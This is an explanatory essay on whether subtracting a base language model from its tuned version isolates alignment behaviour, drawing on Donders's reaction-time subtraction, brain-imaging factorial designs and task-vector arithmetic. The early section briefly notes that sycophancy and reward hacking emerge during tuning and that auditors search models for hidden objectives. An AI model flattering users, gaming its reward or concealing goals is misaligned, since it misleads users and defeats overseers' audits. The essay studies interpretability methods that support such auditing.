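# Can subtracting a base model from a tuned model isolate alignment behavior?

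## Subtraction as a method and what it would mean for a tuned model

Developers train a language model in two phases. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next piece of text across a large body of general writing, which produces a base model. Post-training continues training the same network until it acts as an assistant, and the result is a tuned model. Much of post-training aims at alignment behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest, and following instructions. The two models share an architecture, so every number in one has a counterpart in the other, and a researcher can subtract the base model from the tuned one in the hope that the difference is the alignment behavior and little else. Whether it is depends on an assumption that psychologists encountered long before computers existed.

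The main appeal of subtracting a base model from a tuned one is that the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argued this in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, on the grounds that tuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes. (The compute claim dates from June 2025, and it weakens as developers spend more on post-training.) Dumas and colleagues also gave a safety reason, which is that several worrying behaviors emerge during tuning, including sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on a training task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). They conceded that base models can probably show these behaviors too, but said tuning likely changes how often and when. Auditors, who look for hidden objectives or rare bad behavior in deployed models, also have reason to compare models,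 because ordinary tests can miss what their designers did not think of. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, and *Diff Mining* (2026) both give this reason for comparing two models instead of examining one.

Researchers call the practice model diffing, after the "diff" that shows a programmer which lines of a program have changed. LessWrong's *Model Diffing*, a reference page, credits Anthropic's interpretability team with popularizing the phrase, and quotes the team's hope of reviewing a new model by how it differs from one already deployed, "to isolate and interpret these changes". The software comparison also suggests a limit, since changing one line of a program can break a function that nobody edited. Tuned models stay remarkably close to their pretrained versions in their weights, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable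 Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes, but the small size of the difference doesn't make it separable from everything else.

### Donders and the timing of thought

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders published his method for timing mental processes in *The speed of mental processes* (1868). Nobody can time a decision directly, because it always happens between seeing and moving. Donders proposed interposing "some new components of mental action" between a signal and the response to it, and measuring how much longer the response then took (translation quoted in Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, *Donders is dead*, 2015).

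That required three tasks. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a draft textbook chapter, describes them using lights and buttons and lists the components Donders thought each task involved. The times below are invented for illustration.

| Task | What the subject does | Supposed components | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | Presses a button when a light comes on | Perceive, move | 200 ms |
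| Response to one stimulus only | Presses for green, does nothing for red | Perceive, discriminate, move | 250 ms |
| Choice reaction | Presses left for green, right for red | Perceive, discriminate, choose, move | 330 ms |

Subtracting the simple reaction time from the one-stimulus task time removes the time spent perceiving and moving, leaving 50 ms for telling green from red. Subtracting the one-stimulus task time from the choice task time leaves 80 ms for choosing a button. Both results are invented, but the first is close to the real one. According to Raichle in *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging*, Donders found that discriminating color took about 50 ms.

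Subtraction works only if perceiving and moving take exactly as long in the harder task as in the easier one. This depends on pure insertion, the assumption that a component can be added without changing how the existing components work. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, stated the subtraction method as three hypotheses. First, process A accomplishes the first task. Second, processes A and B accomplish the second task, and A is identical, at least in duration, to the A of the first task. Third, the durations of A and B add up to the total. Pure insertion is the requirement in the second hypothesis that A stay identical. The third hypothesis is a further assumption that can fail separately.

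It helps to write down what the subtraction yields when A does not stay the same. Let $P$, $D$ and $M$ be the times for perceiving, discriminating and moving, with a prime for the times in the harder task:

$$T_{\text{one stimulus}} - T_{\text{simple}} = D + (P' - P) + (M' - M)$$

Pure insertion means that both brackets are zero. Suppose instead that a subject presses the button 20 ms more slowly after having to tell green from red. The subtraction still gives 50 ms, but discriminating took only 30 ms. The error can't be detected from the two average times alone. Sternberg notes that people who used the method often tested neither pure insertion nor addition.

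Some studies found shorter average times in the choice task than in the discrimination task, which would mean that choosing a button took negative time. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* attributes this mainly to practice. People become experts at nearly any task they repeat, and an expert's time does not differ from a novice's by a single component. Donders also had doubts, and in a passage that Alexander and colleagues reprint, he compared the problem to entering a room from two different sides to do something there, where one would hardly expect to leave by a third door after the same interval both times.

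Brain imaging adopted the method in the 1980s, when cognitive psychologists joined the field. Raichle recounts that researchers began to subtract a scan made during a control task from one made during the task of interest. According to *The restless brain*, careful pairing of task and control has dominated the field ever since, although Phillips notes in *Experimental Design* that the assumption of pure insertion has been widely criticized there.

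### What there is to subtract in a language model

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training changes this in stages, whose order and weight differ between developers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example dialogues in which an assistant answers the way the developer wants. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a model of human preferences, in which case the last two stages merge, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Subtracting a base model from a finished tuned model gives the combined result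 of all these stages, including training unrelated to alignment.

Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field that studies such internals, write the activation after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

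$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the input tokens. In each layer, attention ($\text{Attn}$) moves information between positions, and the multi-layer perceptron ($\text{MLP}$) transforms it at each position. Each adds its output to the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

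The chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end, also matters for any comparison. These tokens surround practically every conversation in a tuned model's post-training, but a base model may never have been trained on them. When Dumas and colleagues studied what tuning had added to a small Google model, they found that the template tokens, including the one that closes a turn, were important.

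A model difference is some quantity in the tuned model minus the same quantity in the base model. A researcher can compute it for the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the outputs, the activations, or the features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to some concept.

For a language model, pure insertion would mean that the tuned model still runs the base model's computation and adds something to it. A popular picture of this shows the base model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, and the human-feedback training as a friendly mask on top. Dumas and colleagues describe one use of model diffing as studying the mask without having to study the monster as well. A mask leaves the face beneath it unchanged, but ordinary post-training is not guaranteed to leave the base model's computation unchanged. It can adjust any weight in the network, including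 those that hold grammar and geography, and it selects for good answers without penalizing changes to existing computation. Barez and colleagues define model diffing broadly enough to cover both features that only one model has and shared features that the two models use differently.

Even a change confined to one layer spreads. The sum above may look made for subtraction, but each term in it depends on the terms before. Take a model of two layers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and let tuning replace $f_1$ with $g_1$ while leaving every weight in $f_2$ alone. The difference in the final activation is then

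$$\big[g_1(h_0) - f_1(h_0)\big] + \big[f_2(h_0 + g_1(h_0)) - f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))\big]$$

The first bracket is the new part. The second comes from a layer that tuning didn't change, but whose output differs because its input does. This term corresponds to $(M' - M)$ in Donders's subtraction. The subtraction requires the old layer's contribution to cancel, and it doesn't, even though $f_2$ still computes the same function.

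The comparison with Donders is only an analogy. Donders gave one person two tasks and could not observe anything between the stimulus and the response. Someone comparing two models has both sets of weights, can read every activation, and can run hybrids built from parts of each model. Pure insertion is therefore much easier to test in models than it was in Donders's experiments.

### Three meanings of "isolate"

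People who say that subtraction isolates alignment behavior can mean at least three different things:

1. **Measuring**: finding the total effect of the training on some behavior.
2. **Locating**: finding the part of the tuned model that carries the behavior.
3. **Extracting**: finding a part that produces the behavior by itself when someone adds it to another base.

Measuring a difference is the modest use of subtraction, and it hardly needs the assumption of pure insertion. Suppose a base model refuses 5 of 100 harmful requests and its tuned version refuses 90 (invented figures again). Training raised refusals by 85 points on those requests. It may have done so by adding a refusal mechanism, by rewiring an old one, or by making the model worse at understanding certain requests, but the increase is 85 points in each case. Similarly, the choice reaction in Donders's table takes 130 ms longer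 than the simple one, even if every component changed between the two tasks. Pure insertion is needed only when someone divides the total difference among components.

The difficulty in measuring is choosing a baseline. If both models get the requests inside the chat template, the input includes markers that may mean nothing to the base model. Without the template, the tuned model is working outside its usual format. The two set-ups can give different totals, and neither is simply the right one. A total also holds only for the prompts used. But a researcher can measure without examining the model's internals. Kempf and colleagues compared two automatic methods for finding behavioral differences. One has a language model describe the differences in plain words, and the other looks for interpretable features. An improved version of the plain-language method did about as well as the other and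 typically found more abstract differences.

Locating a behavior in a particular layer, such as refusal in layer 12, also requires that the layer's contribution not depend on what the other layers are doing. The two-layer example fails this condition, because layer 2 shows a large difference even though tuning changed nothing there. Redundancy also makes locating a behavior difficult. Barez and colleagues point out that transformers can hold the same information in many components at once, so a component with a strong causal effect may still be a small part of the mechanism. They use refusal as one example. Researchers have found a direction in the activations that pushes a model toward or away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

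Dumas and colleagues took the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and progressively replaced its layers with the corresponding layers of the tuned version. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid had begun to follow instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked who had trained it, the hybrid answered in the early stages that it was ChatGPT, by OpenAI. It correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. The researchers take this as a sign that the later layers encode the model's specific identity. They guess that the wrong answer arose because the tuned layers represent that the speaker is a chatbot, and the remaining base layers, which learned from the internet, turn "chatbot" into "ChatGPT".

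If the guess is right, the false answer arises only when tuned layers feed into base layers, and is not stored in either set. The later layers may well store the name "Gemma", but the experiment shows this for only one order of replacement, and another order could move the boundary.

Extracting is the most demanding of the three. It also comes with a trap, because adding the whole weight difference back to the original base gives the tuned model, by definition. The behavior returns, and nobody has learned anything. The claim gets content only when the part is smaller than the whole difference or the base is a different one. Write $R(b, d)$ for the refusal rate of base model $b$ with the part $d$ added, and $R(b, 0)$ for the base alone. Moving the part to a second base $b'$ works as hoped if the gain is about the same there, that is, if

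$$\big[R(b, d) - R(b, 0)\big] - \big[R(b', d) - R(b', 0)\big] \approx 0$$

This difference between differences is an interaction, the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. If the part raises refusals from 5 to 90 on the first base and from 5 to 20 on the second, its effects are 85 and 15 points, and the interaction is 70 points. Most of the part's apparent effect on the first base then came from its combination with that particular base. Subtraction on the first base alone would give the 85 points without revealing the interaction.

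Features that summarize the difference between a base and a tuned model may not be enough to extract the tuned behavior. Dumas and colleagues also learned a dictionary of features from the activation differences between the base and tuned Gemma. They used it to reconstruct the difference at a middle layer, added the result to the base model's activations, and ran the sum through the remaining layers of the tuned model. This closed 88 percent of the gap between the tuned model's output and that of a hybrid that ran the unmodified base activations through the same layers. The result is strong evidence that the features summarize what differs at the middle layer. But the upper layers had themselves been post-trained, so the result leaves open whether the same features would have much effect in a model whose upper layers had not.

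*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) approaches extraction more directly, with a method it calls constructive model diffing. The method builds the difference between the models out of interpretable pieces and measures how much of the tuned model's performance they recover. The paper covers "thinking" models, which are tuned to reason at length before they answer. Its hypothesis is that they may learn when to use reasoning mechanisms the base model already has, instead of learning the mechanisms themselves. If that is correct and the construction recovers nearly all of the performance, the extracted part would control only when the mechanisms are used. It might work very well on another base model that has the same mechanisms, but it would have nothing to activate in one that lacks them.

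## Why brain imaging stopped relying on plain subtraction

Brain imaging adopted Donders's subtraction method along with its weak point, the assumption of pure insertion. Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, a review in *Cognitive Neuropsychology*, call it their "first misconception" that the activity left after subtracting one scan from another belonged to the added process. They had helped correct it fifteen years earlier. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (Friston, Price and colleagues, 1996) argued that pure insertion does not hold for the way the brain carries out mental processes, and that experimenters can test the assumption.

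Suppose a task already requires process A, and a researcher adds process B. The brain now has to do A, do B, and fit the two together. Friston and Price (2001), in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, treat this fitting together as a new component in its own right. Write $a$ and $b$ for the responses that the two processes cause separately in some region, and $i$ for the interaction, the extra response (positive or negative) when they occur together. The subtraction then gives

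$$(a + b + i) - a = b + i$$

The result is due to B alone only if $i$ is zero. Two scans can't show whether it is, just as Donders's two average times couldn't. Finding $i$ requires two more scans without A, one with B and one without it.

### The missing fourth condition

Imaging researchers used to design series of tasks much like Donders's. Phillips gives an example with three tasks: say "yes" to a meaningless shape, say "yes" to a picture of an object, and name the object. Subtracting the first task from the second should isolate object recognition, and subtracting the second from the third should isolate name retrieval. Phillips points out two ways this can go wrong. People may silently name a familiar object even when they only have to say "yes", which moves part of naming into the recognition result. Naming may also require more thorough recognition, which moves part of recognition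 into the naming result.

Friston and colleagues added the condition missing from the ladder, in which people name the color of a meaningless shape. This requires finding a word but not recognizing an object. Six people each had 12 positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which track blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The activity levels in the table are invented, but they match the pattern the researchers found in one region, the left inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain toward the back.

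| | Say "yes" | Give a name |
|---|---|---|
| **Colored shape** | 50 (neither process) | 50 (retrieves the color's name) |
| **Colored object** | 50 (recognizes the object) | 58 (recognizes the object and retrieves its name) |

A researcher with only the bottom row would subtract 50 from 58 and credit the region with name retrieval. The top row contradicts this, because retrieving a color's name adds nothing. A researcher with only the left column would conclude that the region plays no part in recognizing objects, yet the right column shows a difference of 8 between objects and shapes. The interaction is the difference between the rows:

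$$(58 - 50) - (50 - 50) = 8$$

In this example, the interaction is the entire effect. The region responded to objects only when people had to name them, so it matters for naming objects even though retrieving a name alone does not activate it.

An interaction shows that two subtractions give different results, but not why. Price, Moore and Humphreys (1996), in *The neural regions sustaining object recognition and naming*, ran a very similar PET study, in which people viewed or named objects and colored shapes. They used the same difference between differences to look for regions specific to naming objects, and found some in the left temporal lobe, the left insula and the right cerebellum. That interpretation assumes that finding the word "dog" and finding the word "red" are partly different processes. If so, comparing object naming with color naming doesn't hold name retrieval constant, and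 the interaction may reflect a difference between two kinds of naming instead of a change in recognition, since the same data fit both explanations.

The inferotemporal finding is also fairly weak. It comes from six people, and the map that Friston and Price reproduced in 2001 used a lenient statistical threshold with no correction for the many locations tested. But the argument for a fourth condition doesn't depend on this finding, because nobody could have looked for the interaction without that condition.

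The practical risk of subtraction is mislabeling a region. Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, imagines a study that finds more activity in part of the visual cortex when people see real words than when they see strings in a false font. The researchers might call it a "word-form area". But the region could respond to any string of letters, and respond more strongly when the reader silently pronounces the string because of input from elsewhere in the brain. Without that input, it might respond equally to words and non-words. Researchers run a similar risk if they call a layer of a language model the "refusal layer" because it differs most between the base and tuned models.

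### Interactions in other tasks

Berkman, Falk and Lieberman (2012), in *Interactive Effects of Three Core Goal Pursuit Processes on Brain Control Systems*, set out to test pure insertion directly, with 31 participants and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which also follows blood flow. They adapted the go/no-go task, in which people respond quickly to most letters but must hold back when they see an X. Participants responded by pushing or pulling a lever. The researchers varied three things:

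- **Goal maintenance:** the instruction to push or pull either stayed on the screen, or disappeared so that people had to remember it.
- **Performance monitoring:** a block of trials either included some X's or had none, and participants knew which.
- **Response inhibition:** on a given trial, people either moved the lever or held back.

Activity in the presupplementary motor area, which helps to control movement, rose when people held back a response, and it rose more when the instruction stayed on the screen. Part of the cerebellum showed the same interaction. Goal maintenance also interacted with monitoring. Premotor and visual areas were most active when both demands were high, while monitoring reduced activity in the supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe, only when the instruction was visible. Berkman and colleagues suggest that a visible "push" or "pull" made holding back harder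 by creating more conflict, though they did not test this separately.

The evidence against pure insertion was limited to part of the brain. Holding back a response activated a wide network, including the right inferior frontal gyrus, and most of that network showed no detectable interaction with goal maintenance. The part of the presupplementary motor area that did show an interaction was small. It covered 18 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), and the minimum for a reportable result was 16. However, failing to detect an interaction in 31 people does not show that the two effects add up.

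Berkman and colleagues could not measure one of the interactions, the effect of monitoring on inhibition, even though these two processes are perhaps the hardest of the three to tell apart. Inhibition trials need an X, and a low-monitoring block by definition has none, so only six of the eight combinations could exist.

Reaction times did not reveal the interactions involving goal maintenance. In blocks with X's, people averaged 548 milliseconds when they had to remember the instruction and 547 when they could see it. In blocks without X's, they averaged 407 and 411. Similar performance is therefore poor evidence that the underlying processes stayed the same.

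How people answer can also matter, even when it seems irrelevant to the question. Jennings, McIntosh and Kapur (1998), in *Mapping Neural Interactivity onto Regional Activity*, followed up a PET experiment they had published with two colleagues in 1997. Twelve people judged whether words stood for living things, which requires knowing what the word means, and whether words contained the letter "a", which doesn't. They did each task three times, answering with a mouse click, aloud, or silently. If processes simply add, subtracting the letter task from the meaning task should produce the same brain map for all three kinds of answer, because the activity from answering cancels out.

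The subtraction produced different maps when people answered with a mouse, aloud or in silent thought. All three maps included the left inferior frontal gyrus, but the increase there was largest with the mouse, smaller with speech and very small with silent thought. A region of the left superior temporal gyrus reached significance only with the mouse. Part of the right frontal lobe was active with the mouse and silent thought but not with speech, and Jennings and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed it because most of them had people answer aloud. The interaction did not show up in accuracy here either, and a later memory test suggested that people had processed the words in the same way each time.

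The 1998 follow-up modeled how the regions influenced one another. It found a set of connections, including one between the left temporal and left frontal regions, that did not differ significantly between the three ways of answering. Most of the differences came from other connections. So part of the network behind the judgment of meaning was stable, but no single subtraction could have separated it from the effects of using the mouse or speaking.

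### The designs that replaced it

The main remedy is the factorial design, which tests every combination of the levels of two or more factors, as the table of shapes and objects does. In their 2011 review, Friston and Price report that their unit had not run an experiment with fewer than two factors for nearly a decade. But Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025) still teach subtraction as a "useful starting point" in *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a portable imaging method related to fMRI, before moving on to designs that test for interactions.

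In a factorial design, a factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factor. Friston and colleagues recommended the main effect as the best measure of what a process does independently of the rest. It works well when the interaction is small. But in the invented table, naming adds 0 for shapes and 8 for objects, so its main effect is 4, which is wrong for both.

Conjunction analysis looks for what several subtractions have in common. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, distinguish two problems with subtraction. One is the interaction, and the other is the difficulty of finding a control task that includes everything except the process of interest. Conjunction analysis addresses the second problem by using at least two pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair may differ in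 many ways, as long as the process of interest is the only difference the pairs share. A region counts only if it shows the effect in every pair.

Jones and colleagues describe a study of disgust that used this kind of logic. People smelled disgusting or pleasant odors, and in a separate scan they watched videos of others doing so. Part of the anterior insula responded more to disgust in both. Both comparisons involved processes other than disgust, but these differed, since one involved smelling and the other watching faces. The inferotemporal region in the table would fail such a test because its naming effect is 8 in one pair and 0 in the other. Conjunction alone cannot separate the process of interest from an interaction present in every pair, so Price, Moore and Friston recommend combining it with a factorial design.

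Parametric designs vary the amount of something over several levels instead of comparing its presence with its absence. Friston describes a PET study in which people saw words for 150 to 750 milliseconds. Activity in the visual cortex rose with duration, but less and less steeply. The researchers needed no word-free control task to learn this, and comparing only two durations could not have revealed the curve. The design still left two possible explanations for the curve, that people attend harder to very brief words or that the visual cortex adapts to long ones.

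A design can be both factorial and parametric. In another experiment that Friston describes, people either repeated a letter they heard or produced words beginning with it, at a range of speeds. In part of the temporal lobe, activity rose with speed when they repeated the letter and fell when they produced words. A comparison at one speed could not have shown those opposite slopes. Phillips lists two limits of parametric designs. They need a quantity that can vary continuously, and without a baseline they can't show what all the levels have in common.

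All these designs become more useful when the researcher manipulates something other than the task. Friston and Price, following Sternberg, distinguish cognitive subtraction from process decomposition. In cognitive subtraction, the researcher changes the task so that it requires a new process. In process decomposition, people do the same task throughout, and the researcher varies the stimuli or the setting in several ways at once to measure how these factors combine. Because no process is supposed to be added or removed, the researcher doesn't have to assume that adding one leaves the others unchanged.

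### Where processes did add up

Sternberg developed this approach for reaction times in the 1960s, as the additive factors method. In one of his tasks, people saw a short list of digits and then had to say whether a test digit had been on it. Posner (2005), in *Timing the Brain*, explains the reasoning. If people first read the digit, then compare it with the list, and then respond, a blurred digit should slow only the reading, and a longer list only the comparing. Each delay should be the same whether or not the other is present. For two factors with an easy level (0) and a hard level (1), the prediction is

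$$T_{11} - T_{10} - T_{01} + T_{00} = 0$$

where $T_{10}$ is the time when only the first factor is at its hard level, and so on. The left side is the interaction in reaction time. Additive factors therefore test an assumption that Donders had to make.

Stanislas Dehaene applied the method to a task in which people decided whether a number was above or below five. The number appeared as a numeral or a word, which affects reading. It was close to five or far from it, which affects comparing. People answered with their dominant hand or the other one, which affects responding. All three factors changed the reaction time, and their effects were additive. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed that each factor's effect had its own timing and location, and later fMRI work supported the division. This is good evidence that people sometimes carry out a task in stages that don't affect one another.

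The same kind of analysis can show which stages are not independent. Posner also reports Sigman and Dehaene's model of people doing two tasks at once. In the model, perception and movement for one task can run independently of the other task, but decisions form a bottleneck, where the timing of each task depends on the other. So within a few hundred milliseconds, some of a person's processing stages can combine additively while others don't.

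A patient known as JB offers a different kind of support. In one influential model, verbal short-term memory has a store that briefly holds the sounds of words and a rehearsal process that repeats them, as when someone mutters a phone number. At 24, JB had brain tumor surgery that left damage where her left temporal and parietal lobes meet. Her speech recovered well, but for decades she could hold only two or three spoken items in mind. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* (Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues, 2017) describes PET scans taken while she picked out letters whose names rhyme with "B". In the control task, she matched unfamiliar shapes based on Korean letters.

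The damaged area, which researchers associate with the store, showed no activity. The main activation was in Broca's area, which they associate with rehearsal. If rehearsal still works in its usual place without the store, then it seems the store can be added to rehearsal or removed from it, as pure insertion requires. Paulesu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that there is "a certain degree" of independence. JB is one person, scanned long after an operation that at first left her severely aphasic, and activity in the usual place does not prove that Broca's area was computing what it computes in other people. The finding also depends on subtracting activity during shape matching from activity during rhyming.

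Damage to one part of the brain can change activity in distant regions during some tasks but not others. Friston and Price report unpublished results from a patient with damage to the left putamen, deep in the brain. A frontal region that helps with articulation showed abnormally low activity when the patient read words correctly, but normal activity when the patient named objects. Testing only object naming would have suggested that the frontal region did not depend on the putamen.

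Researchers who use functional localizers defend another use of subtraction. A localizer is a short separate scan that finds a brain region by its function, for instance by comparing responses to faces and objects, so that the main experiment can measure the response there. In *Divide and conquer*, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues argued that a function's location varies slightly between people, so a region defined by function is easier to compare across people than a fixed set of coordinates. They added that testing a few regions takes far fewer statistical comparisons than testing the whole brain, and that a full factorial design can use scanning time on combinations that don't interest the researchers.

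Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, replied that researchers who use a separate localizer assume the region is selective for faces in every context. If people do one task in the localizer and another in the main experiment, researchers cannot tell how much of the selectivity depends on the task. Friston and Henson proposed making the face comparison a factor in the main experiment and limiting the search to the region it picks out, which keeps the statistical advantage. Their proposal handles interactions well but does less to address the burden of extra conditions, since some questions need only one comparison. Both sides agree that the face comparison is a useful way to find a region.

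### What carries over to language models

The logic of these experiments applies to language models better than their results do. An imaging subtraction compares two tasks in one brain, whose wiring stays roughly the same from scan to scan. Interactions arise because what a region does depends on what other regions are doing. Subtracting a base model from a tuned one compares two systems on the same input. A component from the base model may behave differently after tuning because it receives different input, like the unchanged second layer in the earlier two-layer example, or because training changed the component itself. The imaging results illustrate the first cause but don't provide an estimate of how often post-training produces the second.

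Scanning the same person before and after learning a skill would more closely resemble comparing a base model with a tuned one. So would patient studies, which compare a changed brain with an unchanged one on the same task, but they also show the risk of examining one change at a time. Friston and Price describe three patients with damage along two pathways that support reading, one through the parietal cortex and the other through the putamen and insula. Two patients had damage to only one of these regions and read normally. The third had damage to all of them and read poorly. Either pathway was enough for normal reading, so testing each separately would have made both look unnecessary. Similarly, if a researcher undoes a tuned model's changes one layer at a time and the model still refuses each time, changes that contribute to refusal could look unnecessary.

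Some reasons to expect interactions in the brain apply less to transformers. Jennings and colleagues note that additivity requires processing to run forward in steps without feedback, and the brain has many feedback connections. In a transformer, later layers cannot influence earlier ones at the same token position. But a lack of feedback does not guarantee additivity, as the two-layer example shows, and transformers have other kinds of feedback. The text a model generates becomes part of its input. During training, the updates to early layers also depend on how later layers use their output, so the layers adapt to one another.

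Brain imaging and model comparisons differ even more in measurement noise. A PET study of six people can miss a sizable interaction because its data are noisy. A model run twice on the same text gives practically the same activations, so a researcher can measure even tiny interactions and will almost never find one that is exactly zero. It is therefore more useful to ask how large the interaction is compared with the effect under study. The main uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and from having only one tuned model, which counts as a single subject. Berkman and colleagues could generalize about people because they had thirty-one participants, but a study of one base model and its tuned version samples only one training process, however many prompts it uses. Conjunction analysis suggests a partial solution, which is to compare several base models with their tuned versions and look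 for differences common to all the pairs.

The base model may also be a poor control, just as saying "yes" is a poor control task if people silently name the object while doing it. But the hybrids of base and tuned layers described earlier supply conditions that a plain comparison of the two models lacks. Imaging has no equivalent, since nobody can combine a person's visual cortex from before learning with their frontal lobe from after it.

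## Weight differences and their interaction with the base weights

The simplest difference to compute between a tuned model and its base is the difference in their weights. The subtraction is exact, but each weight's effect on an answer depends on the other weights that the signal passes through, so the difference may not correspond to a separate piece of behavior.

### Why the same change has different effects

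Two layers are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by $B$ and the second multiplies the result by $A$. Tuning then adds $b$ to the first layer and $a$ to the second. For an input of 1, the output changes by

$$(A+a)(B+b) - AB = aB + Ab + ab$$

The table works this out for two bases that receive the same weight change, $a = b = 1$.

| Base weights | Output before | Output after | $aB$ | $Ab$ | $ab$ | Difference |
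|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A=2$, $B=3$ | 6 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| $A=0$, $B=3$ | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

In $aB$, the change to the second layer multiplies the old first layer's output. In $Ab$, the old second layer multiplies the change to the first. Both terms contain base weights, which the subtraction was meant to remove. The last term, $ab$, is the interaction between the two changes. On the first base, changing only the second layer raises the output from 6 to 9, and changing only the first raises it to 8. Those gains of 3 and 2 add up to 5, but making both changes raises the output by 6, and the extra 1 is $ab$.

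Real layers multiply by matrices, for which the equation still holds, but they also contain nonlinear functions, for which it doesn't. A Taylor expansion covers the general case approximately. Let $\theta$ be the base weights, $\Delta$ the weight difference, and $f(x;\theta)$ one of the model's logits for a text $x$. Then

$$f(x;\theta+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

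Here $g$ contains the rate at which the logit changes with each weight, and $H$ contains the rates at which the entries of $g$ change with the weights. Both depend on the base weights and the text. If $\Delta$ is the sum of two parts, $u$ and $v$, the last term splits into one piece each for $u$ and $v$ and a cross term $u^\top H v$, which is the interaction. In the two-layer example, the cross term is $ab$ and the expansion is exact.

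Interactions shrink quickly when the changes are small. If tuning raises both layers by 1 percent, the output rises by 2.01 percent, and the interaction accounts for only 0.01 of those percentage points. Tuned weights usually stay close to the base weights, which is the main reason to hope that subtracting weights works. The argument is weaker for deep networks. With 32 layers in a row, each raised by 1 percent, the output rises by 37.5 percent instead of 32 percent, so interactions make up about 15 percent of the change. These examples treat the network as a chain of multiplications that all grow together, which a real network is not, so only experiments can show how close the effects of its weight changes come to simply adding up.

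### Adding and subtracting task vectors

The first large set of experiments came from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight tasks such as recognizing cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For each task, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and called the result a task vector. Then they added several task vectors to the original weights at once, multiplied by a scaling factor they chose using held-out data.

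Models with two added vectors kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the separately tuned models. With all eight vectors added, the best model kept 91.2 percent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares this with the 99.4 percent that a single model reached after training on all eight tasks together. The network could evidently learn all eight tasks, so the loss comes from adding changes that were trained separately.

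Ilharco and colleagues also subtracted task vectors. They trained GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments until 57 percent of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The toxic share of the original model's output fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size changed neither the toxic share nor how well the model predicted ordinary text.

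Subtracting a vector has exactly the opposite effect of adding it only if interactions are negligible. In the two-layer example, adding the vector raised the output by 6, but subtracting it ($a = b = -1$) lowers the output by only 4, from 6 to 2, because the interaction is positive in both cases. The toxicity figures can't be used to detect such an asymmetry, because a rate of 4.8 percent can fall by at most 4.8 points.

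A third experiment is close to the factorial logic of brain imaging. To get a model that could judge whether Yelp reviews were positive without any labeled Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues combined three vectors:

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}} \approx \tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}} + \tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}}$$

The "text" vectors came from training the model only to predict the words of the reviews. The equation estimates the fourth cell of a two-by-two table of website and task, on the assumption that the interaction between them is zero. In the smallest model, accuracy on Yelp was 88.6 percent after training on Amazon labels alone, 89.9 percent with the combined vectors, and 91.1 percent after training on real Yelp labels. The combined vectors therefore closed about half of the gap in the smallest model, and 0.1 of 0.5 points in the largest.

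### The condition under which vectors add

One possible explanation for these successes is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion matters. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* by replacing CLIP with its first-order approximation and adding the same eight vectors. Adding the vectors to the smallest ordinary model raised average accuracy from 48.4 to 71.4 percent. With the approximation, accuracy reached only 57.1 percent, so the higher-order terms contributed a good part of the gain.

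Their alternative explanation is weight disentanglement. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the sets of inputs that belong to two tasks, with no input in both. The weights are disentangled if

$$f(x;\theta+\tau_1+\tau_2) = \begin{cases} f(x;\theta+\tau_1) & \text{for } x \text{ in } D_1\\ f(x;\theta+\tau_2) & \text{for } x \text{ in } D_2\\ f(x;\theta) & \text{for all other } x\end{cases}$$

Each vector may change the model nonlinearly, as long as it does so only on inputs from its own task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how often the second vector changed the model's answer to an image from the first task. The answer rarely changed near the original weights, but it changed more often when they scaled the vectors beyond their trained size.

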